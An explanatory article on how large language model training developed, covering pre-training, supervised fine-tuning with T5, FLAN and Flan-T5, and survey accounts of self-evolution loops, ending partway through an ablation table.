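# How the training of large language models developed, from pre-training to self-evolution

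## The four stages and the ideas they rest on

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. By picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process, it can write a letter, a proof or a working program. The rules for these calculations come from training rather than from a programmer. Developers now train a model in several stages, which differ in the material used and in how success is measured. In the late 2010s the material was mostly ordinary text from books and the web, which the model learned to predict. Developers then added worked examples of tasks, later people's judgements of which answers are better, and more recently problems, answers and judgements that models produce themselves.

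### Basic concepts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over other tokens, such as "a" or "known". The model computes these probabilities with a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in this calculation that training can change are called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

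Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and that measure is the loss. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (all the training that comes after pre-training), gives the usual one for language models. For each token in a training text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, flip the sign, and add the results up:

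loss = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 1% adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a step called a gradient update.

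Two more terms, reward and policy, come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives scores. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many rounds it settles on switching the heater on when the room is cold. The score is the reward, and the rule for choosing an action in each situation is the policy. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action, so the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible answer a probability. The model usually receives one reward for the complete answer rather than one for each token.

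### From predicting text to self-evolution

*A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, April 2024) set out the four-stage account. It describes three stages that models such as GPT-4 had already gone through: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and alignment with human preferences. It presents self-evolution, in which a model learns from experience it generates itself, as the next paradigm rather than a completed stage.

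| Stage | Data that go in | Signal that trains the model | Who supplies the signal | Landmark models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Very large collections of unlabelled text | The token that was hidden or came next | The people who wrote the text, for other purposes | BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Pairs of inputs and desired outputs | The desired output, token by token | Annotators and the makers of labelled datasets; later also other models | T5, Flan-T5 |
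| Human alignment | Prompts, the model's answers, comparisons between answers | A score from a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer | People who compare answers | InstructGPT |
| Self-evolution | Tasks and answers that the model generates or selects | The result of a check, or a model's own judgement | A program, an environment, another model or the model itself | AMIE, WizardLM-2 |

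Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss formula, a sum of logarithms, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*. In fine-tuning, the model sees an input x, and the sum covers only the tokens of the desired output y. The two stages differ only in their data, but the effect on behaviour is large. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences that included the dates of Bush's terms.

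Tao and colleagues had practical reasons to look beyond human alignment. Labels and comparisons cost money, and people find it hard to write or judge answers to the hardest tasks. Meta had also already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so more real-world text might not improve models much further. Tao and colleagues took as their precedent the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game programs. AlphaGo started from records of human games, while AlphaZero played only against itself. The analogy is weaker for language models because the rules of Go determine the winner without error or expense, and most tasks people give a language model have no such rules for judging the answer.

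Their two main examples are also less pure cases of self-evolution than AlphaZero. AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations, practised on simulated dialogues, but they say its developers mixed those dialogues with supervised fine-tuning data. They cite Microsoft's WizardLM-2 for exceeding the first version of GPT-4, but that result is for the finished model and doesn't show how much self-evolution contributed.

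### Imitating a source and learning from judged attempts

The stages rest on a simpler distinction, between copying a source and learning from one's own attempts. Take the question "What is 17 times 24?" To teach by imitation, somebody writes out a solution ending in 408, and gradient updates make each token of that solution more probable. To teach by judged attempts, the training program has the model answer several times, for example eight, checks which answers end in 408, and makes those more probable and the others less so. This second method needs a person or program that can recognise a correct solution, but nobody has to write one. The model must also get the answer right at least occasionally, because eight wrong answers all receive the same score, which gives no basis for making one more probable than another.

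Lambert contrasts instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of human alignment. Instruction tuning works token by token and pushes the model towards one specific response. RLHF works on the whole response and uses information about which of several responses is better, so it can also steer the model away from a response. Huang and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good examples. Preference data pair each prompt with a better answer and a worse one, so the model can also learn from the bad example.

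RLHF thus already belongs partly with the judged attempts. The model produces its own answers and a score decides what happens to them. In outline, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and β sets the price of moving. Both halves of the formula keep a tie to imitation. The reward comes from a model that developers fitted to people's recorded choices, so it copies human judgement even though it does not copy human answers. The KL penalty holds the policy near a model that did learn by copying. "Imitation-based" is a fair label for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning; for human alignment it is at best half right.

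The distinction is also unclear when a developer samples many answers from a model, discards the poor ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The loss is the ordinary imitation loss, but the model generated the text and a judge selected it. To tell which kind of learning is taking place, one has to know who wrote the text and whether anything judged it, as well as the loss formula.

### The self-evolution loop

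Tao and colleagues describe self-evolution as a repeating cycle of four phases. Round t has an objective, Eᵗ, which combines an ability with a direction of change. In their example, the ability is reasoning and the direction is improving its accuracy. If the ability were school algebra, the objective could be to solve algebra problems more accurately.

In experience acquisition, the current model Mᵗ obtains tasks Tᵗ, writes solutions Yᵗ and receives feedback Fᵗ. If the tasks are equations to solve, the model may make them up unaided, derive them from a textbook it is given, or pick them from an existing pool. The feedback may come from the model grading its own work or from an outside source, such as a program that substitutes the answer back into the equation.

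Refinement turns this raw experience into suitable training data. The simple way is to filter, keeping only the solutions that passed a check. When there is no checker, a common substitute is to keep the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on, such as the most frequent value for an equation. The other way is to correct the solutions, for instance by showing the model the right value and asking it to derive that value.

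Updating produces the next model, Mᵗ⁺¹. It can either change the weights or store lessons in a memory that the model reads before its next attempt. Evaluation then measures the result and sets the objective for the next round, Eᵗ⁺¹. For example, if the model now solves linear equations but fails on quadratic ones, the next objective is to solve quadratic equations.

Tao and colleagues list further pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment as the methods for changing the weights, and these are the earlier stages. Self-evolution has no update rule of its own, but it changes who provides the tasks, answers and judgements, and it repeats the process. It is perhaps better seen as a way of running the earlier stages than as a fourth stage.

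The survey also covers many methods that do not go through the full loop. Many entries in its table of methods have nothing under feedback or refinement. One is UltraChat, a method for generating conversations from collected text. A model produces training data, another training run uses the data, and the process can end there. A stricter definition would exclude such methods.

### How much the model does for itself

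Tao and colleagues grade self-evolution by how much a person must specify. At low autonomy, the person sets the objective and designs every part of the loop, and the model runs it. At medium autonomy, the person still sets the objective, but the model works out how to generate tasks, obtain feedback and update itself. At high autonomy, the model would find its own weaknesses, choose its own objectives and build its own methods. In 2024, they placed most existing work at the low level.

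A newer scale classifies research by who checks the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by whether a person reviews each change (human in the loop), a person audits the outcomes of an automatic signal (human on the loop), or no person reviews anything (closed loop). Nearly all the papers fall in the middle group. These papers study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed evaluator that the system does not alter. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement in general as improvement according to some evaluator. A system can be low on Tao and colleagues' autonomy scale and still be a closed loop, for example if a researcher designs every detail of a pipeline and then lets it run with nobody checking. Chen and colleagues also warn that they can see only what AI companies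 publish, so their count may not reflect the most advanced work.

Part of the reason people still design the loops seems to be the amount of compute that feedback requires. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), self-evolving methods rely on feedback that takes little compute to obtain, such as checking an answer, running code or computing a benchmark score. If a model proposed a better way to train language models, testing that one proposal would take a full training run.

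*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires self-improvement to have two properties. The first is autonomy, which means that no person annotates or corrects anything once the loop is running. The loop can still use outside components, such as teacher models, reward models and verifiers (anything that judges whether an answer is right). The second is continuity, which means that each round builds on the output of earlier rounds. By this definition, a small model that automatically learns from a larger model's corrections every night is improving itself, but a model that a developer fine-tunes once on its own best answers is not.

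*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) draws the boundary differently, applying the term only when the signal for improvement comes from the system's own activity, such as records of its actions or critiques it has written. Ready-made answers from a teacher would presumably not count. The paper also separates updates to the model from updates to the scaffolding around it, meaning the prompts, memory and tools. A workable compromise is to define self-evolution as repeated training or adaptation on experience that the model itself generates, without a person in each round, regardless of who or what judges the results.

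### An account drawn up afterwards

The four stages are neater than the history, and a single paper can belong to two of them, as the T5 paper does. It was largely a study of pre-training, and Yang and colleagues list its web corpus, C4, among the foundational collections of training text. But Tao and colleagues cite T5, along with Flan-T5, as an example of supervised fine-tuning, and T5 does have a connection to that stage. Lambert counts it among the works that recast every task as text in and text out, which made it straightforward to train one model on many tasks and so prepared the way for instruction tuning.

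The stages also did not arrive in order. Lambert dates the first use of reinforcement learning from human preferences on language models to 2019, before instruction tuning took off. STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning and which the survey groups under self-evolution, dates from 2022, the same year as Flan-T5 and InstructGPT.

Later writers divide the sequence differently. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and gives the reward. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, organizes developments by year, listing mid-training for 2024 and RLVR for 2025. Mid-training is a phase on selected text between pre-training and post-training, which the four stages do not list separately. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RLVR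 "the de facto new major stage" in a year-end review that Willison (2025) quoted.

RLVR therefore takes roughly the place that Tao and colleagues had given to self-evolution. Whether it counts as self-evolution depends on the definition. The model learns from its own attempts in an automatic, repeated loop, which meets Yang and colleagues' definition. But when engineers choose the problems and write the checker, it is at the lowest of the survey's three levels of autonomy.

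## Pre-training by predicting text

Pre-training needs no labels, because the text itself contains the tokens the model has to predict. Google's BERT (2018) predicted missing tokens from the text on both sides, while OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) predicted each token from the text before it. BERT did better on the tests of the time, but later stages of training built mostly on GPT-2's approach.

### Loss and perplexity

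Developers usually report the loss as an average per token, which makes texts of different lengths comparable. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the three losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits:

average loss = (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits

perplexity = 2² = 4

Perplexity converts the loss back into a number of choices. At a perplexity of 4, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, the same loss is 1.39, and e to the power 1.39 is again 4. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's charts show this natural-log average as log-perplexity.

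Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64, which is the probability of the whole text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, write this as

p(x) = Π p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

so lowering the loss is the same as making the training text more probable. It is also the same as compressing the text better. An ideal code based on the model would store the three tokens in 6 bits. Without any prediction, three tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would take about 47 bits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, builds on this equivalence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

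A model can also lower its loss by memorising, so developers measure it on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data.

### Filling gaps with BERT

BERT and the GPT models are Transformers. In a Transformer, each layer recalculates a list of numbers for every token, drawing on the lists of other tokens. In the first GPT, a token could draw only on tokens to its left. This makes it harder to understand a sentence such as "She sat on the bank and watched the river", where "river" settles the meaning of "bank" but comes later. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted every layer to use the tokens on both sides. But information about a token would then reach its own position through its neighbours, and the model could copy the token instead of predicting it.

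Their solution was to hide some of the tokens. For each passage, the training program picks 15% of the positions at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, about 120 become masks, 15 become random tokens and 15 stay the same. In the paper's example, the program picks the last word of "my dog is hairy". The model usually receives "my dog is" followed by the mask, but sometimes it receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. In each case it is trained to give a high probability to "hairy", and the loss covers only the picked positions.

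The mixture is used because the mask symbol never appears once the model is in use, so a model trained only on masks might be badly prepared for normal text. With the mixture, any visible word might be wrong, so the model has to keep a useful representation of every token. The mixture made little difference when Devlin and colleagues retrained the whole model for a task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained with the mixture scored 84.2 and one trained with masks alone scored 84.3.

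BERT was trained on a second exercise at the same time. Given two stretches of text, the model had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the examples it did, and in the other half it came from elsewhere in the collection. The exercise was meant to teach relationships between sentences, which matter for tasks such as matching a question with a passage. When Devlin and colleagues left it out, accuracy on one such task fell from 88.4% to 84.9%, but it hardly changed on several others.

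The pre-trained model, which had learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, could not yet perform any of these tasks. For each one, the researchers added a single output layer and continued training on labelled examples. The larger BERT needed only 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights, on top of its 340 million, to sort sentence pairs into "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". This fine-tuning changed the old weights too, so each task had its own copy of the model. Pre-training took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, but any of the paper's fine-tuning results took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

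On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT scored 80.5 and the first GPT 72.8. Part of that gap came from BERT's larger size, since a smaller BERT, built to match GPT, averaged 79.6 against GPT's 75.1 on a slightly different version of the score. BERT was also trained on about four times as much text. To isolate the effect of direction, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model on BERT's data and compared it with a gap-filling model, both without the sentence exercise. Using context from both directions was clearly better for finding the answer to a question in a passage, the task in SQuAD, where the gap-filling model scored 87.9 and the left-to-right model 77.8.

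BERT was poorly suited to writing because it learned to fill a few gaps in an otherwise complete passage, whereas a writer must choose each word before the following ones exist. Devlin and colleagues note that the version of the Transformer that can generate text sees only the left context. Gap-filling also learns less from each passage, since only 15% of the tokens contribute to the loss, while a left-to-right model learns from all of them.

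### Continuing text with GPT-2

GPT-2 had a simpler training task than BERT and was trained on much more text. Radford and colleagues wanted varied web pages without the gibberish common in bulk downloads of the web, so they collected pages from links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. After cleaning, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the first GPT.

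Researchers hoped that such a model would learn tasks without labelled examples, because people demonstrate tasks in ordinary writing. Some of the web pages quoted a French sentence and then gave its English translation. To predict the English words well, a model has to translate. Radford and colleagues described a supervised task as estimating p(output | input, task), and all three can be written as one sequence of text, such as an instruction to translate, then the English, then the French. They argued that because supervised training counts only the output tokens of that sequence, a perfect predictor of the whole sequence would also be perfect on the task. This argument does not establish how much text or how large a model it would take to get close.

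To test this, the researchers gave GPT-2 tasks with no further training (zero-shot). It beat the previous best results on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. For CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a document, they supplied the document, the conversation so far and "A:", then let the model continue. GPT-2 scored 55 F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much the model's words overlap with the reference answer. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. A supervised system based on BERT came close to the human score of 89. Some of GPT-2's success came from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

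GPT-2 did worse on other tasks. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. The summaries scored 21.4 on an average of word-overlap measures, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Removing the hint cut the score to 15.0, so the model had learned that the phrase introduces a summary. Its translations from French into English scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had filtered out non-English pages and later found only 10 megabytes of French in the data. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up.

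Larger models did better on nearly every task. The smallest of the four models in the paper answered fewer than 1% of the factual questions correctly. The improvement with size was perhaps the most important finding for later work, since it suggested that the weak results might improve with scale alone.

### Examples in the prompt

In the translation test, the researchers had placed a few pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence" before the sentence to translate, to show the model what to do. In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and made this technique, called few-shot prompting, the main way of setting a task. A prompt might contain "cheese = fromage", "bread = pain" and then "apple =", and the natural continuation is "pomme". The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect once the prompt is gone.

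Examples helped most where a plain prompt left the task unclear. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and most of its errors were reasonable next words that could not end the sentence. Blocking very common words, which seldom end a sentence, raised its score to 63.2%. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% when the prompt included solved passages in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made it clear that the answer should be one final word.

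Few-shot prompting removed the need for a separate copy of the model for each task. This is one reason later developers built on left-to-right models, even though Radford and colleagues doubted whether size would make up for reading in one direction. Another reason is that the later training stages all require a model that can generate text. Reinforcement learning also uses the probability of each whole answer, which a left-to-right model computes by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each successive token. Google's T5, which reads its input in both directions and writes its output from left to right, also met these requirements, but it used one network for reading and another for writing.

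### What a base model lacks

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues text. If the prompt is a question, an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is a second question, because questions often come in lists. The LAMBADA errors are a small measured example of this, since the model continued the text well but did poorly at the intended task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, calls the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of its prompt. About half of its samples on familiar topics were reasonable, but it could do poorly on technical ones. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject without reason or described fires burning under water.

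The loss also does not distinguish a true statement from a false one that people often write. GPT-2 gave California as the largest US state by land area, with a probability of 59%, and named Montana as the state on Montana's western border. A larger model gets such facts right more often because accurate knowledge helps predict accurate text. But training still does not favor the true answer when the prompt resembles the kind of page that contains errors.

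A base model has a great deal of knowledge and skill that a suitable prompt can bring out. Raschka says that pre-training supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. This division is slightly too simple, because later training can also teach new skills, but it explains why a better base model makes every later stage easier.

### Scaling laws and the supply of text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues measured how the loss depends on scale, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The programming podcast CoRecursive uses their plots to explain why adding hardware kept working. Test loss falls as a power law in computing power, in the amount of data and in the number of weights, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For computing power C, the law has the form

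loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 3.0, the first tenfold increase brings it to 2.67 and the second to 2.38. Progress is predictable, but each further step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and lowers the loss by less.

Data has to grow along with the model. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's Gopher model, which had four times as many weights but was trained on much less text with about the same computing power. The result suggested training on roughly 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need 20 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.

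People do not write new text at anything like that pace. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a wide margin of error, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. In a December 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, argued that pre-training in its familiar form would end because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Developers can train on good text more than once or add text written by models, but it was unclear at the time whether these substitutes were as good as new human writing.

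### The fall in loss in 2026

For a while the evidence seemed to support Sutskever. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on held-out code from the company. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

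In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later one. OpenAI associates a loss of 0.76 with its models' first groundbreaking results in mathematics. At that loss, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) is 47%, up from 40% for GPT-4.

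A power law in computing power does not predict this kind of speed-up if spending grows at a steady rate, so something else must have changed. It may have been the measurement. The held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, although the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. OpenAI also switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. Without a correction, the switch could have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it would not by itself explain the drop in 2026. A third possibility is that OpenAI put more code into its training data, which would lower the loss on code without an equal gain on other text.

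The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power than before. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. If gw is right, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the company has used up its backlog of research.

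Data from a second company make it harder to attribute everything to OpenAI's particular history. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, and it also falls over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a sharp drop for an unreleased model from November. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and one steep drop is weak evidence of a trend. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, well below outside estimates. A good part of the improvement must therefore come from better methods, not only larger training runs.

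The claim that pre-training could not improve models further was therefore wrong as a forecast, although it described OpenAI's results from 2023 to 2025 fairly well. The published curves do not settle the narrower worry about human text, because they show that models predict better but not how much of the training data people wrote, how often developers repeated it, or how much came from other models.

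They also cover only part of what makes a finished model capable. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet Faisal reports scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The differences came largely from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good base models, scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, which may use far more reinforcement learning.

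## Supervised fine-tuning, from single tasks to instructions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pre-trained model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. BERT needed a separately fine-tuned copy for every task. By the end of 2022, a single fine-tuned model could follow written instructions, even for tasks it had not been trained on. Researchers changed how they wrote the tasks and how many they mixed together, but they hardly changed the loss function.

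### The loss and three ways to write a task

For an input x and a desired output y of n tokens, the loss is

SFT loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to n

Suppose the input asks for a French translation of "The dog runs", and the model gives the tokens of "Le chien court" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. A left-to-right model reads the request and the answer as one sequence, but the training program sets the loss on the request's tokens to zero because the model needs to learn to answer requests rather than write them.

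A sentence from a film review can show how the format of the data changed. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) quotes it from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from reviews. The sentence praises a director who "artfully bends technical know-how" and is labelled 1, for positive. The instruction in the table below comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021).

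| Form | What the model receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-style class label | A special classification token and the review | Class 1, from an output layer with two classes |
| T5 text string | "sst2 sentence:" and the review | The word "positive" |
| Instruction | The review and "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" | The word "positive" |

The BERT-style model learns to output only a class number, so a task with three classes needs a new output layer. T5 writes its answer as text, so every task can use the same output layer. But the "sst2" prefix in T5's input is only a dataset name, and the model can learn what to do with it only from that dataset's examples. An instruction describes the task in words the model learned in pre-training, so a user can set a new task by writing a new instruction.

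### T5 and the text-to-text format

Google's T5 was partly a way to compare training methods fairly. Raffel and colleagues put every task in the same text format, so they could use the same loss and model design for translation, summarization and classification. They even wrote numbers as text, so a model rating the similarity of two sentences produced strings such as "2.6". In classification tasks, they would have counted any answer that wasn't one of the possible labels, such as "hamburger", as wrong, but no trained model ever gave one.

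T5's pre-training also has text as its input and output. In span corruption, the training program replaces short runs of tokens with different markers, and the model has to write out the missing tokens. For example, with A, B and C as the markers, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" might become "Thank you (A) me to your party (B) week". The model would then have to write "(A) for inviting (B) last (C)", where the final marker ends the answer.

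For the final T5, the program removed 15% of the tokens, the same share as for BERT, in runs that averaged three tokens. In a passage of 500 tokens, it would remove 75 tokens in 25 runs. The model then writes about 100 tokens, including the markers, instead of all 500. Most of the gap-filling variants scored about the same, so the researchers recommended choosing among them mainly by how much computation they required.

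The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that produces about 20 terabytes of web text a month, much of it menus, error messages and gibberish. Raffel and colleagues took the text from April 2019 and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with any word on a list of obscenities, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicated computer code. They also removed repeated passages and pages not clearly in English. This left about 750 gigabytes, which they named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. A model trained on the unfiltered text did worse on every benchmark.

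They also tested how much a shortage of text would matter by training on repeated samples of C4. Their standard model scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE tests. Repeating a small sample 64 times did not lower that score, but repeating a much smaller one 4,096 times cut it to 59.3.

Other experiments changed one part of the method at a time. T5's design, with one network for reading and another for writing, scored 71.4 when trained to fill gaps, while a left-to-right model trained to predict the next token scored 56.5. Both needed about the same computing power. T5 had twice as many weights, but that was not the reason for its lead, because a version whose two networks shared their weights still scored 70.7. Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned every model before testing it, whereas the appeal of GPT-3 was that it could do tasks from a prompt alone, so these results may not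 conflict with the industry's later choice of left-to-right models.

A single model trained on all the tasks at once scored 67.3 on SuperGLUE and did worse than copies fine-tuned separately on each task. It was hard to mix the tasks in the right proportions, because a model can memorise a small dataset before it has learned enough from a large one. Fine-tuning the model on each task afterwards brought the score back up to 71.0.

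The largest T5 had 11 billion weights and trained on about a trillion tokens. It set records on 18 of 24 tasks and scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where the previous best was 84.6 and people scored 89.8. It set no records in translation, perhaps because its pre-training text was in English. To get the record scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, the researchers still fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task.

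### FLAN and T0 on unseen tasks

Wei and colleagues, also at Google, wanted one model that could do tasks it had not been trained on. They started from LaMDA-PT, a left-to-right model with 137 billion weights that had only been pre-trained. When they gave it "The dog runs" and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

Researchers built FLAN by fine-tuning a language model on 62 existing datasets, which they sorted into 12 clusters by type of task. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which turned the task around, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. Before testing the model on a cluster, they left every dataset in that cluster out of the training data, so the version that judged film reviews had not trained on any sentiment data. They had to train a separate model for each cluster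 they tested, but this gave much better evidence of generalisation than leaving out a single dataset, since other datasets in the same cluster might contain the same task.

With no solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 51.0% for the base model, close to guessing, to 92.6% for FLAN. Under the same condition, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count somewhat favors FLAN because it uses the template that did best on a set of labelled examples. Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already involved continuing a text. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

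Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or only from training on many tasks by also training models without instructions. Across four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, compared with about 47 for a model given only the task and dataset names before each input, and 37.3 for one given only the inputs. More datasets per cluster also helped, but extra templates for the same dataset made almost no difference.

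On unseen tasks, instruction tuning improved the results of models with 68 and 137 billion weights but worsened those of models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks took up all the capacity of the small models.

Results from T0, a model from an open research collaboration, suggest that the necessary size depends on the method. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a version of T5 with 11 billion weights. Span corruption had taught T5 to write only missing pieces, so they started from a version further trained on 100 billion tokens to continue text in the ordinary way. They held out four types of task from fine-tuning. T0 improved on its base model on every dataset in these four groups and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11, at about one-sixteenth of the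 size. Unlike in FLAN, more prompts per dataset helped, raising the median score and making the model less sensitive to wording.

### Flan-T5 and the number of tasks

In late 2022 Google merged these collections with others and fine-tuned T5 on the resulting 1,836 tasks. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists the fine-tuned model, Flan-T5, in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion weights. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) then measured how much each part of the method contributed.

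The training data included few-shot prompts, zero-shot prompts, which have no solved examples, and chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for the reasoning before the answer. For example, if a chain-of-thought prompt asks how many unbroken eggs a shop has left after four break from three boxes of 12, the desired output first gives the original total of 36, then subtracts four to get 32.

Longpre and colleagues retrained a 3-billion-weight model several times, leaving out one ingredient each time. They tested each version on tasks from the training collection and on MMLU, which was not in the collection and tests knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects.

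| Training data | Practised tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Chain-of-thought tasks, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mixture | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
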